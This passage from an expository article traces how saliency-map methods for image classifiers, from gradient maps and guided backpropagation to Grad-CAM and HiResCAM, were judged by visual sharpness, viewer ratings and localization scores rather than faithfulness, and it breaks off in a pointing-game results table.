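# How visual appeal and object localization shaped image saliency methods

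## What a saliency map is and how it is computed

A saliency map gives each pixel or region of a picture a score for its importance to a model's output. Software usually draws it as a heat map over the picture, bright where the scores are high. Researchers make these maps mostly for image classifiers, programs that put a label such as "tabby cat" or "boat" on a photograph. A classifier contains millions of numbers, and nobody can tell from reading them why it gave a photograph a particular label.

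Two 2013 papers started this line of work: Zeiler and Fergus's *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* and, a month later, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman's *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. Researchers then proposed many other methods, often recommending them for the sharpness of their maps or for how well the bright areas matched boxes that people had drawn around objects. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues reported that guided backpropagation, one of the sharpest methods, gave nearly the same map after they replaced the classifier's learned weights with random numbers. The way these methods compute their maps helps explain this result.

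### A classifier and its scores

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each stored as three numbers (red, green and blue). An image classifier turns these numbers into one score for each label it can assign. The classifiers discussed here are convolutional neural networks, which work in layers. In the network that Zeiler and Fergus examined, the first layer slides 96 filters, each a small grid of weights, across the photograph. At each position, the network multiplies a filter's weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. The sum is the filter's response. One filter responds strongly to slanted edges, another to a patch of some color. The grid of responses from one filter is called a feature map, and the next layer slides its own filters over the first layer's feature maps. Zeiler and Fergus found that the second layer responded to corners and edges, the fourth to things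 like dog faces, and the fifth to whole objects.

After the filters comes a ReLU, short for rectified linear unit: relu(x) = max(x, 0). It lets a positive number through unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A unit that receives a negative number is inactive for that photograph, and a tiny change to its input makes no difference to anything above it. Many networks also shrink the feature maps by max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write the whole chain as

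$$f(x) = W^m \phi(W^{m-1} \phi(\dots \phi(W^1 x + b^1) \dots) + b^{m-1}) + b^m$$

where x is the image, each W is a table of weights, each b is a set of constants and φ is the ReLU.

A training program, not an engineer, sets the network's weights. It repeatedly measures how far the outputs are from the correct labels and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Zeiler and Fergus trained their network on 1.3 million labeled photographs from 1,000 classes, which took about twelve days on one graphics card. Everything the finished model has learned from the photographs is stored in its weights. A network with the same layers and random weights classifies no better than chance.

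A classifier gives each class $c$ a score $S_c$, called the class score or logit. The softmax then turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1, $P_c = e^{S_c} / \sum_j e^{S_j}$. Most saliency methods explain the logit. The probability of "boat" can go up merely because the score for "car" went down, while $S_c$ concerns only one class. Simonyan and colleagues gave this reason for using the logit in a companion technique, which generates an image with a high score for a chosen class.

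### The gradient map

Suppose first that the classifier were a plain weighted sum, $S_c = w \cdot x + b$. A pixel with weight 5 would then raise the score by 0.5 for every 0.1 of added brightness, and the weights themselves would rank the pixels. A real network bends at every ReLU. But close to one particular photograph, Simonyan and colleagues pointed out, a weighted sum approximates it, and the weights of that sum are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels:

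$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}$$

A backward pass computes the gradient map. It starts at the class score and works back through the layers, multiplying by the local rate of change at each step, as the chain rule prescribes. Training uses the same procedure to find how the error depends on each weight. For a saliency map, the weights stay fixed and the pass continues to the pixels, so one pass gives the scores for the whole image. Simonyan and colleagues then took the absolute value and, for color images, the largest value among the three channels. The resulting map doesn't show whether increasing a pixel's value would raise or lower the class score.

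"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" interprets the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel as showing which pixels need the least change to move the score the most, and adds that one can expect such pixels to lie on the object. This is an expectation about classifiers, since the derivative is not defined in terms of objects.

Gradient maps tend to look like scattered noise, and they can also give a score of zero to a feature that matters, a problem called saturation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) demonstrates this with a single-ReLU network, f(x) = 1 − relu(1 − x). As x goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, reaches 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though the change in x caused the change in output. This violates the paper's Sensitivity(a) requirement that if an input differs from a reference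 input in only one feature, and the outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero score.

Three remedies keep the true gradient and process it further. Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's own value, $x \odot \partial S_c / \partial x$, where ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. In a plain weighted sum, this product equals the pixel's contribution to the score. Adebayo and colleagues list it as a way to address saturation, but in the one-ReLU example it still gives 2 × 0 = 0.

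Integrated gradients, the proposal of Sundararajan and colleagues, does solve that example. One picks a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of evidence, for photographs usually a black image, moves in a straight line from the baseline to the photograph, and averages the gradients met on the way:

$$E_{\text{IG}}(x)_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

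With the baseline at 0 and the input at 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change in the input, 2, gives 1, the full change in the output. In general, the scores of all pixels add up to the difference between the output for the photograph and the output for the baseline, a property called completeness. In practice, a sum approximates the integral, which takes 20 to 300 calls to the network according to "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks". In a network that codes black as 0, a black pixel gets a score of 0 from both gradient times input and integrated gradients with a black baseline, whatever the weights are, so part of the photograph's own pattern enters the map.

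SmoothGrad deals with the noise. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, make n copies of the photograph, add random noise to each, compute a map for every copy and average them:

$$E_{\text{SG}}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} E(x + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

E can be the gradient map or any other gradient-based map. Averaging cancels the random speckle and keeps the steady part. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), averaging loses some local precision because the result describes a neighborhood of the photograph, while the plain gradient describes the photograph itself.

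### Changing the backward pass

Another family, the modified backpropagation methods, changes the backward pass itself. Zeiler and Fergus developed DeconvNet (short for deconvolutional network) to display the pattern in a photograph that excites a given feature map. The method keeps one response, sets the rest of that layer to zero, and runs the network's operations in reverse: it puts pooled values back where the maxima had been, applies a ReLU to the signal, and applies the same filters flipped. Zeiler and Fergus included the ReLU because feature maps in the forward pass are never negative, so they reasoned that a valid reconstruction should not be either. Simonyan and colleagues then showed that, apart from this treatment of the ReLU, the procedure amounts to computing a gradient.

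Guided backpropagation (GBP) comes from Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*. They had built a network without max pooling, on which DeconvNet gave no recognizable picture for the higher layers. Their solution combines the gradient's rule with DeconvNet's. Write y for the number that a ReLU received in the forward pass and R for the signal that arrives from above in the backward pass. The gradient passes R on where y > 0, and DeconvNet where R > 0. GBP demands both. Take three units with backward signals of −2, 3 and 1, the second of them inactive:

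| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | active | inactive | active |
| Signal from above | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| Gradient passes | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| DeconvNet passes | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| GBP passes | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The −2 means that a stronger response from unit 1 would lower the class score. DeconvNet and GBP both delete this evidence against the class. DeconvNet also passes on the 3, although that unit contributes nothing to this photograph's score. Suppose one pixel feeds all three units with a weight of 1. The gradient gives it −2 + 0 + 1 = −1, so brightening the pixel lowers the score. DeconvNet gives the pixel 4 and GBP gives it 1, both with the wrong sign. Both methods delete negative values again at every ReLU further down.

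Springenberg and colleagues acknowledged that DeconvNet and GBP compute an "imputed version" of the gradient rather than the true gradient. They said they dropped the negative signals because these come from neurons that reduce the response under study, and they reported that this produced sharper pictures.

### Coarse maps from a late layer

Class activation mapping (CAM) skips most of the backward pass. It needs a network that averages each of its last feature maps $A^k$ to a single number and computes the class score as a weighted sum of these averages, with weights $w_k^c$. The map is the same weighted sum without the averaging, $\sum_k w_k^c A^k$, which shows where in the picture the score came from. Few networks have this structure. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) reports that the VGG-16 classifier's error rate rose by about three percentage points when it was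 rebuilt for CAM.

Grad-CAM removes the restriction by taking the weights from the gradient. For each feature map of the last convolutional layer, one averages the derivatives of the class score over all Z positions and uses the result as the weight:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad E_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

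On a CAM-type network, Grad-CAM's weights are the same as CAM's, up to a constant factor. In VGG-16 the map has only 14 by 14 cells, so it looks like a soft blob when enlarged to the size of the photograph. The blob depends on the class. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues got a map over the cat for "tiger cat" and one over the dog for "boxer", whereas the two GBP maps were nearly identical.

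To have fine lines as well, they multiplied the two maps pixel by pixel:

$$E_{\text{Guided Grad-CAM}} = E_{\text{Grad-CAM}} \odot E_{\text{GBP}}$$

Grad-CAM decides which region stays visible. All the fine detail inside it comes from GBP, along with whatever is wrong with GBP.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the class score backward through the network, dividing it among the units of each layer by fixed rules until it reaches the pixels. In a ReLU network without the bias terms b, one common version equals gradient times input. Excitation Backprop, by Zhang and colleagues, passes a probability of "winning" down from the class unit, and each unit divides its share among the units below that excited it.

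### Faithfulness and plausibility

If a classifier's training photographs show nearly every boat on water and hardly anything else on water, it can learn to give a high "boat" score based on ripples alone. Two saliency methods might explain such a classifier's answer for a photograph of a sailing boat with different maps, one marking the hull and sail and the other marking the water.

The first map is plausible, meaning that it convinces a person, because it highlights the boat, which is what a person would point to. But it is unfaithful. Faithfulness is how far an explanation reflects what the model actually computes and uses, or in the words of Selvaraju and colleagues, its ability to "accurately explain the function learned by the model". The map of the water is faithful, but a viewer who doesn't know that the classifier relies on the water may well take it for a failure of the method.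 Sundararajan and colleagues noted that a strange map may come from a bad method or a bad model, and that it is hard to tell which. The case is realistic, since Wang and colleagues recall a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

Selvaraju and colleagues hold that faithfulness and interpretability trade off, since a completely faithful explanation would be the entire network, which nobody can take in. Simplicity is not the issue in the boat case, because a map of the water is as easy to read as a map of the boat. The water map seems wrong only because viewers expect the boat to be highlighted. If the classifier had used the hull, the first map would have looked exactly the same, but it would have been faithful as well as plausible.

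### Selection pressure

Selection pressure is the effect of a criterion that decides which methods get published, adopted and copied. Suppose a researcher tries several rules for the ReLU and keeps the one that gives the cleanest maps. A reviewer finds the figures convincing, and an engineer later picks the tool whose output is easiest to read. Each choice is sensible, and nobody needs to want an unfaithful method. But nobody compared the maps with what the network computes, so a method whose maps look clear because of the photograph is selected as easily as one whose maps look clear because of the model.

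The literature gives some reason to think that visual appeal and object localization did influence researchers' choices. The survey *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) calls it a major limitation of visualization research that the interpretation typically rests on visual inspection by the same researchers who proposed the method. In *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) compared several methods on two photographs and saw clear progress, with GBP the sharpest. Selvaraju and colleagues wrote that a "good" explanation should localize the target class in the image and have high resolution. The boat map meets both criteria. They also defended the ReLU in Grad-CAM's formula partly because maps without it localized objects less well, but they tested faithfulness separately.

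Preferring clean maps does harm only when the cleaner map is less faithful, which is not always so. Some of the speckle in a gradient map may be a fault of the gradient as an explanation, and a method that removes that speckle makes the map both cleaner and more faithful. The look of a map doesn't show whether cleaning it made it more or less faithful. Sundararajan and colleagues also distrusted the available experiments, and chose their method by axioms such as Sensitivity(a). But axioms, too, favor some methods over others. The plain gradient violates Sensitivity(a), as do GBP and DeconvNet, yet for a classifier that is a plain weighted sum, the gradient map is the learned weights.

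## How sharp pictures and viewers' ratings were used as evidence

Papers introducing a saliency method usually included a page of example maps, and these pictures were most of the evidence for DeconvNet, GBP and SmoothGrad. From 2016 on, researchers also paid people to answer questions about the maps. Both kinds of evidence are much stronger when the test involves the network itself, and the papers differ considerably in how much it does.

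### Pictures beside photographs

To show what a feature map responds to, Zeiler and Fergus took its nine strongest responses in a set of photographs held back from training. They used DeconvNet to project each response down to the pixels and printed the projections beside the matching patches of photograph. The patches in one group seemed to have little in common, but the projections revealed a shared feature, the grass behind the objects. This example supports the method because a person choosing what to highlight would probably not have chosen the grass.

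Zeiler and Fergus also tested the network by sliding a gray square across a photograph and recording, at every position, the probability of the correct class and the activity of the strongest feature map in the fifth layer. The activity dropped sharply when the square covered the region that the projection displayed, which they took as "validating the other visualizations". The test covers three photographs and checks only location, so any drawing confined to the right region would pass, wherever its lines came from. In two of the photographs, the strongest feature map and the class probability also depended on different things. In a picture of a car, the feature map responded to the lettering, while the class probability depended most on the wheel. In a picture with people and a dog, the feature map responded to the faces, while the class probability depended on the dog. A correct picture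 of one feature map can therefore be a poor explanation of the class score.

Zeiler and Fergus's most practical evidence was an improvement to AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet image classification competition. After pictures of its first two layers showed gaps and artifacts, they shrank the first layer's filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and moved them in steps of 2 pixels instead of 4, and classification improved. Part of the credit goes to displaying the first layer's filters directly, which doesn't require DeconvNet.

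Springenberg and colleagues offered much less evidence for GBP, which takes up a few paragraphs in a paper about whether networks need max pooling. They printed gradient, DeconvNet and GBP maps of four photographs and reported a "striking difference in image quality". DeconvNet relies on max pooling, which their network lacked, so they added it after training. They admitted that this might explain DeconvNet's poor results, and repeated the comparison on a network trained with max pooling, where GBP again looked cleaner. They concluded that GBP gives "sharper visualizations of descriptive image regions" than earlier methods. They also called its reconstructions "significantly more accurate", but never defined accuracy. They didn't test whether covering parts of a photograph or altering the network changed the maps.

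In fairness, they wanted a first impression of how far they could run their network backward, from the responses of a high layer to a picture. For that purpose, a result that resembles the photograph is a reasonable sign of success. Such a resemblance is much weaker evidence when people use the same method to explain why the network chose a label.

### Judging by eye, with reasons

When Smilkov and colleagues introduced SmoothGrad, they acknowledged that "there is no ground truth", so they followed earlier papers and compared maps by eye. They looked for visual coherence, meaning, for example, that the highlights lie only on the object. They also looked for discriminativity, meaning that in a photograph of a monkey and a spoon, the map for "monkey" should concentrate on the monkey. Judging maps by visual coherence assumes that the model relies on the object itself. If a model recognized a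 boat by the water under it, a faithful map would highlight the water and fail the test.

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" reported that, in a random sample of 200 photographs, SmoothGrad's maps were consistently more coherent than those of the plain gradient and integrated gradients. Guided backpropagation gave "the most sharp maps" but was "prone to failure", especially on uniform backgrounds. It also seemed the worst at telling two classes apart, and the paper left open why.

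They also chose the method's settings by eye. Noise of 10 to 20 percent of the pixel range gave a good balance between a sharp map and the structure of the original photograph, and they saw little further change beyond 50 noisy copies. Taking absolute values made the maps clearer on ImageNet photographs, and without a cap on the few most extreme values, a map could come out almost entirely black. Multiplying a map by the photograph also sharpened it, though they warned that some of that sharpness may come from the photograph itself. Maps from two methods can therefore look different partly because they were displayed differently.

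Smilkov and colleagues based their argument for averaging partly on the network's behavior. They took a photograph, moved a tiny step toward a noisy copy of it, and plotted the derivative for a single pixel along the way. The two ends looked the same to people and the network classified every step correctly, yet the derivative swung strongly. If that is typical, the gradient at one photograph is a poor guide to the network's behavior nearby, and an average is a better summary. This is a reason to smooth, but it doesn't show that the smoothed map marks the pixels the network relies on. Smilkov and colleagues called their explanation a conjecture and conceded that nobody can tell in advance whether the speckle "reflects an underlying truth" about the network.

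### The Grad-CAM studies

Selvaraju and colleagues tested their maps on people and on the network. For the study with people, they used photographs that contained exactly two labeled kinds of object, taken from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection with 20 kinds. They made a map for each kind and showed the maps to 43 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They asked the workers, "Which of the two object categories is depicted in the image?" According to the short version of the Grad-CAM paper, the answer options were the two kinds in the photograph. The researchers collected nine answers for each of 360 maps.

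In the second study, 54 workers compared maps from AlexNet and VGG-16. VGG-16 is the more accurate network on this collection, with a mean average precision (a standard accuracy score) of 79.09 against AlexNet's 69.20. Selvaraju and colleagues used only photographs that both networks had labeled correctly. The workers rated which network seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to +2, where +1 meant slightly and +2 clearly in favor of VGG-16.

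The third test did not use viewers. Selvaraju and colleagues covered one patch of a photograph at a time with a gray square, as Zeiler and Fergus had done, and recorded how much the class score changed. They then compared the patches' ranking by score change with their ranking in the map. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were the same, and 0 would mean they were unrelated. They averaged the correlation over 2,510 photographs.

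| Map | Workers who named the right class | Rating of VGG-16 over AlexNet | Rank correlation with occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeconvNet | 53.33% | not tested | not reported |
| GBP | 44.44% | +1.00 | 0.168 |
| Grad-CAM | not tested | not tested | 0.254 |
| DeconvNet × Grad-CAM | 61.23% | not tested | not reported |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 61.23% | +1.27 | 0.261 |

Guessing between two options is right 50 percent of the time. Identical maps for the two classes would also give 50 percent, because a viewer who gives the same answer to both is right about one of them. Workers did no better than that with GBP. The naming study thus showed GBP's weak class sensitivity two years before the randomization tests, and Selvaraju and colleagues drew attention to it. Workers did better than chance with Guided Grad-CAM, but they still named the wrong class in almost four cases out of ten.

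The reliability study is harder to interpret. Workers had been unable to tell from GBP maps which class was being explained, yet they still picked out the better network with them. VGG-16 and AlexNet differ in number of layers and filter size as well as in what they learned, so workers may have preferred how maps look when they come from VGG-16's layout. Because the study compared only two networks, it can't separate that preference from a response to what the networks learned. Selvaraju and colleagues also overstated the result a little when they wrote in the short version that workers scored VGG-16 as "clearly more reliable" with Guided Grad-CAM, since the score of +1.27 is nearer to "slightly".

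Only the occlusion test bears on faithfulness, and most method papers of the time had no comparable test. Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM scored higher than GBP, CAM (0.208) and a version of Excitation Backprop (0.220). Still, a correlation of 0.26 is weak, and covering patches is a rough way to find out what a network uses. Patches are also coarse, which probably favors blob-like maps over maps made of thin lines.

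### A sharp map times a localizing map

Selvaraju and colleagues built Guided Grad-CAM because they found neither of its parts, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation (GBP), sufficient alone. Grad-CAM localized the class, as its scores against hand-drawn boxes also suggested, but its coarse heatmap doesn't show why the network chose "tiger cat" over another kind of cat. GBP could add the stripes and pointed ears.

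In Selvaraju and colleagues' results, the fine lines seem to have added little beyond their looks. Multiplying Grad-CAM by GBP raised the correlation with occlusion only from 0.254 to 0.261. In the naming study, Grad-CAM scored 61.23 percent whether it was multiplied by GBP or by DeconvNet. Selvaraju and colleagues noted that DeconvNet did better than GBP on its own, "although Guided Backpropagation is more aesthetically pleasing". They used GBP in the product because DeconvNet's maps had artifacts and GBP's were less noisy. Choosing by appearance did not lower the score in the naming study, but it brought into a popular tool a component whose lines nobody had checked against the network. Guided Grad-CAM later failed as GBP did when Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights.

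Selvaraju and colleagues also altered a photograph of a cat and a dog imperceptibly, so that VGG-16 assigned a probability above 99.99 percent to "airliner" and close to zero to "boxer" and "tiger cat". Grad-CAM's maps for the boxer and the cat still highlighted the right animals, which they presented as evidence of robustness. They may be right, if the network's late layers still responded to the animals. But a person looking at the two neat maps would have had no hint that the network now gave both animals almost no probability.

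### From liking a map to trusting the network

Grad-CAM tends to mark only part of an object, and when a photograph has several objects of the same kind, it tends to fade some of them out. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, explain this with an example of three feature maps, each with 80 cells, that detect something in 15, 4 and 2 cells. The derivative of the score is 1 at those cells and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM averages over all cells, so the weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, and anything detected only by the third feature map almost vanishes. Grad-CAM++ instead uses a weighted sum of the positive derivatives, which gives all three feature maps a weight of 1 in this example. The fuller map is also more accurate here, because each detected cell has the same effect on the score.

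Chattopadhyay and colleagues showed 250 photographs to 13 viewers who knew nothing of deep learning. Each photograph came with its class name and two maps, one from Grad-CAM and one from Grad-CAM++. The viewers picked the map they felt best described the object, or "same". Each photograph carried one point, divided according to the votes. Grad-CAM++ got 109.69 points, Grad-CAM got 56.08, and "same" got 84.23. Chattopadhyay and colleagues concluded that their method "invokes greater trust in the model".

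Both maps came from the same VGG-16, however, so if a viewer trusts the model more after seeing the fuller map, the method has raised trust in a network that is no better than before. The photographs also came from the five classes that VGG-16 recognized best, where it is least likely to have relied on something odd. Viewers were asked about the object, a question they could answer without knowing how the network works.

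Chattopadhyay and colleagues acknowledged in their introduction that human evaluation and agreement with boxes "need not correlate with the actual factors responsible for the network's decision", and they added tests on the network. In one, they gave VGG-16 only the highlighted part of each photograph. On ImageNet photographs, its confidence fell by an average of 36.84 percent with Grad-CAM++ and 46.56 percent with Grad-CAM. Part of Grad-CAM++'s advantage may come from the size of its highlights, since a bigger highlight leaves more of the photograph in place. But this test measures how the network responds, so it supports Grad-CAM++ as an explanation much more than the 13 viewers' ratings do.

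Wang, Naidu and colleagues (2020), in *SS-CAM*, repeated the rating study with a method they promoted for its "visual sharpness". Score-CAM weights each feature map by how much the class score rises when the network sees only the part of the photograph that the map covers. Their method averages those weights over noisy copies. They called Score-CAM's map of a bull mastiff "highly unreliable" because it spread over the whole picture. That conclusion follows only if the network ignored the dog's surroundings, which they didn't check.

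Ten lay viewers chose which of six maps gave "more insight to the captured object" for each of 250 photographs. They most often chose the version of SS-CAM that adds noise to the input, which received 20.60 percent of the choices, against 14.92 for Score-CAM and 9.76 for Grad-CAM. An even split over the six maps and the "not sure" option would have given each about 14 percent. Wang, Naidu and colleagues again called this result trust. In their own test of how much confidence the network lost, where lower is better, the same version of SS-CAM scored 90.17 percent, Score-CAM 90.07 and Grad-CAM 89.69. These differences are too small to matter, so the maps that viewers chose most and least often did about equally well on this test.

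### A preferred map that misreports the computation

In the studies so far, nobody knew which locations the network had used. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, worked with networks where one can calculate this for the last convolutional layer. HiResCAM leaves out Grad-CAM's averaging step and multiplies each cell of a feature map by its own derivative:

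$$E_{\text{HiResCAM}} = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k$$

If a single feature map has two cells, both with the value 2, and the class score weights them by 3 and −1, the score is 6 − 2 = 4. HiResCAM gives the cells 6 and −2, which are their actual contributions to the score. Grad-CAM averages the weights to 1 and gives both cells 2, so the cell that lowered the score appears to support the class as much as the other cell does.

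Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM is right in this sense for any network that ends in one fully connected layer, where each class score is a weighted sum of all the cells in the last convolutional layer. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map for networks with CAM's structure, which include the standard ResNets. Neither method has a guarantee for networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16. The proof also covers only the cells of the last convolutional layer, each of which depends on a large area of the photograph.

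Draelos and Carin then had 42 Mechanical Turk workers compare Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on 250 photograph-class pairs, showing the unlabeled maps side by side in random order. For each pair, five workers judged which highlight was bigger, which was smoother or rounder, and which was more focused on the named object, for a total of 3,750 answers. Workers more often found Grad-CAM's map smoother in all 20 classes, bigger in 16, and more focused on the object in 18. For sofas, 80 percent found Grad-CAM's map more focused, and 13 percent chose HiResCAM's. If Draelos and Carin had chosen a method by these ratings, they would have picked Grad-CAM, even though its maps departed from the model's calculation.

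They argue that such ratings roughly estimate how much the highlighted region overlaps the object, which tests an explanation only if the network always uses the object. They add that if people could draw the regions a network uses, nobody would need explanation methods. Still, a faithful map sometimes matches what people expect. On chest CT scans, Grad-CAM suggested that a network had used the heart and the body wall to find lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM's maps highlighted the lungs, so a radiologist would presumably have preferred HiResCAM's faithful maps.

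### What a rating can establish

Only viewers can show whether a map is legible, whether they can tell from it which class it explains, and whether it makes them more confident. The experimenters in the naming study knew the right answers, so a method could fail, and GBP did. Failing is informative because a map that looks the same for "cat" and "dog" can't explain why the network scored one above the other, unless the network used the same pixels for both. Passing proves less, because a program that didn't use the classifier and only outlined the named object would get nearly every answer right.

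Viewers' ratings of which saliency map looks better, or describes the object better, don't show which map is more faithful to the network. The viewer sees a photograph, a label and a map, and none of these reveals what the network computed. Even if good classifiers mostly use the object, so that a map on the object is probably faithful, preferring such maps can favor an unfaithful method. Suppose a network uses the object in nine photographs out of ten and the background in the tenth. A faithful method marks the object nine times, while a method that always outlines the most prominent thing marks it ten times. Viewers who prefer maps on the object will rank the unfaithful method higher. The two methods differ only on the tenth photograph, where an explanation would have been most useful.

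Whether maps help people do a job, such as spotting a faulty network, is a separate question that needs studies with measured performance.

### Clean maps in recent work

Clean maps remained appealing after the randomization tests. In 2023, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* still recommended SmoothGrad for "much clearer attribution maps" and described them as more interpretable and closer to human expectations. *AdaptGrad* (2024) also tries to remove noise, but defines it in a way that doesn't depend on a viewer. SmoothGrad's random copies sometimes contain values outside the permitted range, and *AdaptGrad* attributes part of the remaining speckle to these out-of-bounds samples, a share it puts as high as 12.62 percent. Correcting this fault in the procedure is a better reason to produce a cleaner map than a preference for how clean maps look.

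Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) list trust among the main benefits of explanation in the introduction to their survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. They also warn that methods applied after training, the family all these maps belong to, "may compromise faithfulness" because the explanation may not follow the true reasons for a prediction. Three works are too few to tell how common it still is to argue from sharpness, but the textbook, at least, still taught readers to value maps that look right.

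## Localization scores and the pointing game

Ratings require new viewers for every new method, but large photograph collections already contained boxes that people had drawn around the objects, and a program can easily compare any number of maps with those boxes. Agreement with the boxes became a standard score for saliency methods. The score came from weakly supervised localization, a neighboring field that tries to find an object's position with a model trained only on image labels, which are much cheaper to collect than boxes. A map that finds the object serves that purpose even if the classifier relied on something else, but an explanation has to show what the classifier relied on.

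### From gradient maps to boxes

Simonyan and colleagues connected the two in the paper that introduced gradient maps. They entered their maps in the localization contest of the 2013 ImageNet challenge, where an entrant names five classes for each photograph and draws a box for each class. A guess counts if the class is right and the box overlaps sufficiently with a hand-drawn one. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union:

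$$\mathrm{IoU}(A, B) = \frac{\text{area}(A \cap B)}{\text{area}(A \cup B)}$$

Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and the usual threshold is 0.5. A box around a dog's face that takes up a fifth of the box around the whole dog has an IoU of 0.2, so it fails even if the network recognized the dog by its face.

Simonyan and colleagues foresaw that a map might highlight only the most distinctive part of an object, so they used it as a starting point. They sampled object colors from the 5 percent of pixels with the highest saliency and background colors from the 30 percent with the lowest. GraphCut, a standard segmentation program, then sorted the photograph's pixels into object and background, and they drew a box around the largest connected piece of object. This procedure had a top-5 error of 46.4 percent, meaning that all five guesses were wrong for that share of photographs. The winner, which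 had trained on boxes, had an error of 29.9 percent. The procedure beat the team's own entry from the year before, an older kind of system that had also trained on boxes and had an error of 50.0 percent. However, the color segmentation, which worked from the photograph, contributed to the result, and Simonyan and colleagues gave no score for the maps without it.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced CAM in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* and tested it on the same task. They kept the part of the map above 20 percent of its maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region. With one box for each of the five most likely classes, their best network had a top-5 error of 42.9 percent on the test photographs. They then submitted a tight and a loose box for each of the top two classes and a loose box for the third, because this had helped on the validation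 photographs. The error fell to 37.1 percent, close to the 34.2 percent of an AlexNet trained on boxes. This 5.8-point drop was larger than CAM's 3.5-point lead over the 2013 gradient entry before the change.

The network's layout also affected the score. The standard GoogLeNet classifier, whose last feature maps have 7 by 7 cells, had a localization error of 49.3 percent on the validation photographs. Zhou and colleagues' modified GoogLeNet, with 14 by 14 cells, had an error of 43.0 percent, although it classified slightly worse. They attributed the difference to the finer grid. They also wrote that CAM can highlight "exactly which regions of an image are important for discrimination". The fact that a CAM map adds up to the class score supports this claim about explanation better than the localization results do.

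In *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, Dabkowski and Gal (2017) explicitly proposed localization as a possible metric for saliency maps. They trained a second network, the masking model, to mark a small region that is enough for the classifier to recognize the class and whose removal stops the classifier from recognizing it. The correct label was known in their test, so they scored only the box. For GoogLeNet, the masking model's boxes were wrong for 36.9 percent of photographs.

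Dabkowski and Gal also scored a centered rectangle covering half of each photograph. It was wrong for 46.3 percent of photographs, a lower error rate than CAM (48.1) or LRP (57.8) and less than five points higher than the gradient map (41.7) or GBP (42.0). The rectangle uses neither the classifier nor the photograph's content, and it does well because many ImageNet photographs have one large object in the middle. The nearly equal scores for the gradient map and GBP also did not reveal the difference that Adebayo and colleagues found between them a year later.

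### The pointing game

A box score depends on how someone turns a map into a box. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, designed a test that needs only the map's highest point. It works as follows:

1. Take a photograph and a class that appears in it according to the annotations. The classifier's own answer plays no part.
2. Compute the map for that class, enlarge it to the size of the photograph and find its maximum.
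3. Widen the annotated region by a margin of 15 pixels. If the maximum falls on any object of the class, count a hit, and otherwise a miss.
4. For each class, compute Acc = hits / (hits + misses), and then average the classes.

Averaging over classes gives a rare class the same weight as a common one. If a method hits 90 of 100 dogs and 2 of 10 buses, its score is (90 + 20) / 2 = 55 percent, although 84 percent of all its points were hits. The margin allows for coarse maps. On a photograph whose shorter side is 224 pixels, a CAM map has only 7 cells along that side, so each cell spans 32 pixels and its center can easily miss a small object.

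Zhang and colleagues ran the test on 4,952 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, which marks objects with boxes, and about 40,000 from COCO, which has more crowded scenes and marks 80 kinds of object with exact outlines. Because pointing is trivial when one object fills the picture, they also reported results on a difficult subset for each class. In this subset, objects of the class cover less than a quarter of the picture in total, and at least one other class is present.

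Their own method, Excitation Backprop, had two versions. The contrastive version computes a second map for an artificial output, "not an elephant", whose weights are those of "elephant" with the signs reversed, and subtracts it, so that whatever both maps highlight cancels out. The table gives the results in percent for GoogLeNet, the one network on which they tested every method:

| Map | VOC, all | VOC, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
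|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center of the picture | 69.5 | 42.6 | 27.7 | 19.4 |
| Gradient | 79.3 | 61.4 | 42.6 | 36.3 |
| DeconvNet | 74.3 | 49.4 | 35.7 | 27.9 |
| LRP | 72.8 | 50.2 | 40.2 | 32.7 |
| CAM | 80.8 | 61.9 | 41.6 | 35.0 |
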